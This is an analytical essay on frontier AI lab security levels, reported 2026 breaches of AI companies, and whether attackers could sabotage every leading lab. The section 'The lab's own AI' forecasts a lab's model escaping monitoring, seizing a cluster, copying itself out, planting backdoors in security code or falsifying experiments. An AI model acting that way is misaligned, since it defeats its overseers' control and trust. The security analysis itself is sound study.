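Anthropic says it has met its own ASL-3 security standard, which should leave it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4 for models with particular dangerous abilities, reserving the highest for AI that can do AI research almost without people. AI Lab Watch, a website that criticises AI companies' safety plans, objects that DeepMind isn't bound to follow these recommendations.

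If DeepMind followed its own advice, it would aim for SL4 at about the time its AI could greatly speed up its research. Other states would then have the strongest motive to sabotage it, and SL4 isn't enough to stop their top-priority operations.

Outsiders have little evidence with which to check such claims. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but outsiders can't learn from a commitment what the auditors found. The institute also wants Anthropic to restore earlier promises to pause, which Anthropic weakened in version 3.0 of its safety policy. Auditors also need an agreed standard. RAND's original report describes its lists of measures as benchmarks, not a complete standard. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists a talk on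 a RAND standard for SL3.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, meaning they should be able to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but not states. This judgement covers the industry as a whole, and a particular lab could be more or less secure.

A lab may also have good reasons to stop at SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 is appropriate for current models. It holds that real assurance would take SL5, but that even a careful company shouldn't pay for SL5 on its own, partly because less careful competitors would pressure it to hurry. At a 2024 workshop that Dean cites, 17 of 27 people agreed that no AI company would achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure or incentives and government help.

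### The forecast in AI 2027

Dean's April 2025 forecast gave separate levels for weights and for *algorithmic secrets*, the ideas and methods behind a model. In his version of the scale, a lab at a given level has a 95% chance of defeating the corresponding attacker, who either has less than two months to steal the weights or is trying to steal a small part of the most important secret information from the past month.

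| Date | Leading American lab: weights | Leading American lab: secrets | Leading Chinese lab: weights | Leading Chinese lab: secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts real companies' security at about the level Dean expected the leading American lab to have in December 2026. This is encouraging for the forecast, but the match isn't exact because RAND requires only that a system "likely" stop an attacker, while Dean requires 95%.

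Dean expected secrets to be much harder to protect than weights. A thief must extract terabytes of data to steal a model, but a month's best ideas might fit in a few kilobytes, and about a thousand employees could probably repeat many of them from memory. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get them. Weak protection of secrets would mostly help a lagging state that wanted to copy a lab's work before sabotaging it.

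The next steps in the forecast look too early. Dean's leading labs reach level 5 (SL5) in December 2027, after a crash programme with government support, but the real SL5 Task Force is now aiming for 2028 or 2029. The group has over 50 participants from AI labs, data centre operators, chip companies and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In May 2025, its co-leader described the goal in *Security* as giving American labs the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart, 2025). The group published its first standard in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could plausibly stop top-priority state operations. Its 43 requirements concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, which labs have to plan years ahead.

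The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is ambitious. At Dean's workshop, only 6 of 27 participants thought a government could bring an entire frontier project to SL5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and spent over $100 billion on it, and 15 disagreed. The task force hopes to avoid this problem by doing the slow work before the decision to switch.

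Current chips are one obstacle. SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* explains that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and that commercial chipmakers don't plan for attackers who can physically tamper with the hardware. RAND is more optimistic about the narrower task of running models that a lab has already trained. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 centres that engineers could build now with proven technology, designed to protect those models from both theft and tampering. Securing training is a different problem, because researchers keep changing the code and need to see the results. A lab could therefore protect its finished models very well and still be vulnerable to sabotage of the next one.

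### The lab's own AI

All these levels assume that the attacker is an outsider or a member of staff. An AI working for the lab starts inside, with a large amount of computing power and permission to change code. Dean estimated the chance that the leading lab's best model could take control of the machines it runs on.

| Outcome | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI runs work on some machines without monitoring, and people can't stop it without shutting the machines down | 30% | 80% |
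| The AI controls a whole cluster, and people have to alter it physically to shut it down | 10% | 50% |
| The AI copies itself to storage outside the lab | 4% | 30% |

Dean's numbers are rough because they start from a poll of ten people. He reduced them to allow for the very strong security in his scenario, but still thought an AI inside the data centre might notice mistakes that outsiders would miss. People might also ask the AI to write the security code, and it could hide a backdoor in it.

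Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, call for labs to defend against theft by their own AI systems and by strong outside attackers. They expect these defences to take years of work and to go far beyond what leading labs did in 2025. They also warn that AI agents working inside a lab might falsify experiments or insert bugs that delay research. An AI that wanted to disable other companies' projects would still have to get through those companies' defences from outside.

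### How people have got into AI companies

In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that it had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. It was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in Anthropic's security. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic says Cathedral attacked Anthropic's own software for several days without success before turning to business software that Anthropic and many other companies buy. Cathedral's AI agents then found a way in in less than 12 hours.

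The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced models. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that, according to Anthropic, the agents didn't reach source code or weights. Anthropic also says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

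Cathedral presented its findings as a warning to the whole country. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Each company has a commercial reason for its account. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, read the findings and considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

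A team of human hackers might have taken much longer, so this case suggests that AI makes it easier to get into a lab. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because the agents found a way into office systems but their direct attack on Anthropic's own software failed. Cathedral also says it kept its access to a minimum, so nobody knows how much further a hostile intruder could have gone before Anthropic noticed.

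A month earlier, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, hacked OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they got into OpenAI's repository on GitHub, a service where companies store code. Reading such code is enough to steal it, but sabotage requires changing it without other engineers noticing and getting the change into the systems that train or run the models.

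*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes another breach, in April 2026. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began releasing the model to selected users. The group could use the model, which is different from having its weights, and Anthropic could withdraw the access.

Spies also use methods other than hacking. In October 2026, police arrested a Saudi citizen on suspicion of bugging a conference room that an OpenAI executive used in San Francisco, according to *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. If the accusation is true, somebody got past OpenAI's physical security.

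These cases show only what victims, researchers and police made public. RAND says that skilled state hackers usually remain undetected for years, and many of its government experts said that most of the advanced operations they knew of had never become public. States therefore probably get in more often than the known cases suggest.

### Sabotage of American data centres

Harris and Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, looked at data centre buildings and equipment, and visited one site in November 2024 with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals. One of the soldiers thought an attacker who already had the right parts could destroy a key component for under $20,000. Harris and Harris say a strike costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months. Cheap additions to the building could block the simplest versions of the attack.

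This would be a physical attack, so the attacker would need people or equipment near the site. A state could arrange that more easily than an AI company, and destroying buildings in another country would be much closer to an act of war than erasing files.

Harris and Harris also worry about sabotage through parts with built-in weaknesses. They say that the great majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small chips that monitor servers and have privileged access to them. Harris and Harris think China will want to infiltrate that company if it hasn't already. Such access could let an attacker damage several labs' equipment at once, as a frontrunner would need to do, but the attacker would have to prepare years ahead. China is better placed to do this than an American lab that wants to disable Chinese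 projects.

Harris and Harris conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Readers can't check most of the evidence, because Harris and Harris don't name most of the more than 100 people they interviewed and blacked out many details to avoid helping attackers. They also want the government to be ready to run a secure superintelligence project, and their findings support that case. Still, the claim that a determined state could get in fits RAND's definition of SL3 and the break-ins of 2026. The claim about a six-month shutdown is much less well supported, because it depends mainly on the judgement of one soldier and the security lead of one data centre.

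### One supplier, several labs

A frontrunner would need a lot of luck to break into each rival separately, but it could improve its odds by attacking something they all use. Several frontier labs rent computers from the same few cloud companies, use the same makes of chip and build on the same free software. RAND's list of attack methods includes tampering with equipment, tampering with outside code that a lab uses in its own, and compromising suppliers who hold a lab's information.

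In October 2026, attackers got into OpenCode Console, which stores the keys that programmers use to pay for AI models. Some users found charges of more than $1,000 on their accounts. OpenCode contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) pointed out that one tool had given the attackers access to customers of all three. The attackers could use customers' accounts, which is far from access to the labs' own systems, but the breach shows how one supplier can be a route to several AI companies.

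The labs are also suppliers to other businesses. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* quotes Heath Mullins of the security company ExtraHop, who said that when most businesses depend on a handful of platforms, a breach of one becomes a problem for everyone who uses it. If a rival's engineers used the frontrunner's AI to write their code, the frontrunner might be able to plant flaws in it without breaking into the rival's systems. A lab worried about this would use its own model to write code.

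When labs share a supplier, a fix prompted by one lab can also protect the others. Cathedral told the makers of the business software about the flaws it had used, and Anthropic switched the software back on after they confirmed a fix. Other customers could get the same fix. An attacker that relied on one shared flaw could therefore lose access to every lab on the same day if any of them noticed.

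Higher security levels should also make labs less alike. At SL3, RAND recommends that a lab's suppliers be as secure as the lab itself. At SL5, it recommends that all software come from the lab or an extremely reliable source. Until labs get that far, a shared flaw is probably an attacker's best chance of reaching most of them at once. The attacker would still have to move from the first foothold to the important machines through each lab's network, and those networks differ.

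### Rivals that can defend themselves

A serious rival has a strong AI of its own, which can look for flaws before an attacker finds them, write fixes and sort through thousands of security alerts. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) described these uses to the US Congress. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He pointed to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which give selected defenders strong cyber models. Early access lets these defenders fix flaws before attackers get a model that can find them.

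The forum's members have also agreed to share information about threats and security flaws, so a warning from the first victim might reach the other five quickly. Chinese labs and xAI aren't members and would have to find out some other way.

These arrangements protect labs better against criminals and foreign states than against the frontrunner itself. A lab that planned to attack would keep its best hacking model to itself, so its rivals would have to defend with weaker ones. As a member of the forum, it could also read their warnings. Its advantage would depend on how far ahead its secret model was. The four-to-seven-month lag that the UK's AI Security Institute found in open-weight models doesn't account for models that labs keep secret.

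Defenders also have practical problems that a better model doesn't solve. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains that AI data centres move so much data that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up. Stopping machines to contain an attack also wastes expensive computing time. A lab in a close race may hesitate to shut down a training run over one suspicious alert, which gives a careful saboteur more time.

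Other defences don't depend on AI. RAND puts backups at SL1, its lowest security level, so any serious lab ought to have them. An offline copy is safe from an intruder who never enters the building. An isolated state project is harder to enter and may also be secret, so the attacker might not know it exists. Isolation isn't a guarantee, though, because the attack methods RAND lists include getting into isolated networks.

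Security varies between countries, but weak security doesn't always make a project easy to disable. None of the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is Chinese, and in 2024 Dean rated the leading Chinese lab's weight security at level 0 because it published its models. An attacker could probably get into such a lab more easily, but could not remove the copies that others had already downloaded. RAND adds that labs find it much harder to protect themselves from their own country's intelligence services when those services use the power of the state. A government could therefore disable domestic labs more easily than foreign ones, with or without hacking.

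### Entering one lab and stopping them all

A capable state could probably already get into a particular frontier lab if it kept trying. A lab at SL3 isn't prepared for the standard operations of state hackers, and RAND's definition implies that the leading groups carry out more than 100 of these a year. Small teams have also used publicly available AI to get into the outer systems of OpenAI and Anthropic.

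Getting in is only the first of several steps. The following figures are invented to show how the steps combine. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of entering a lab's network, a 50% chance of moving from there to the systems that train and store models, and a 20% chance of then doing damage that lasts six months. Its chance of stopping the lab for six months is

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.095, or about 10%.

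An attacker facing eight frontier labs has about a 1 in 150 million chance of stopping all of them if the attempts are independent. If a shared weakness means the attack works on all the labs or none, the chance is still only 10%, because it can't be higher than the chance of stopping a single lab. Raising the chance of breaking in from 95% to 100% hardly changes the chance of stopping a lab, whereas raising the chance of doing lasting damage from 20% to 80% makes it four times as large. Another break-in should therefore have little effect on anyone's estimate, unless the intruders show that they could do lasting damage.

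The 20% figure has the least evidence behind it. The recoveries of Maersk and Saudi Aramco suggest that a lab with offline copies would need only weeks to resume work after an attack on its software. A six-month stoppage would probably require broken equipment or corruption that went unnoticed for a long time.

The attacker also needs enough people. A top-priority operation, as Dean's summary defines it, can take 1,000 people and $1 billion, and the most capable states carry out only a handful. Eight at once could take 8,000 people and $8 billion. For comparison, RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. AI agents could remove this limit by doing the work of thousands of specialists, which is the strongest reason to think that an attack on every lab could become feasible. So far, though, in the UK institute's published tests,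 AI agents have taken over whole networks only in simulations without active defenders.

For now, even the strongest state looks very unlikely to be able to stop every serious project for half a year by hacking alone. A state willing to damage buildings and power equipment would have a better chance against the projects it could find. A private lab would have less reach than a state and more to fear from its own government. If AI hacking improves much faster at one lab than anywhere else, the odds could change within months, particularly while the other labs are still at SL3 and several years from SL5.
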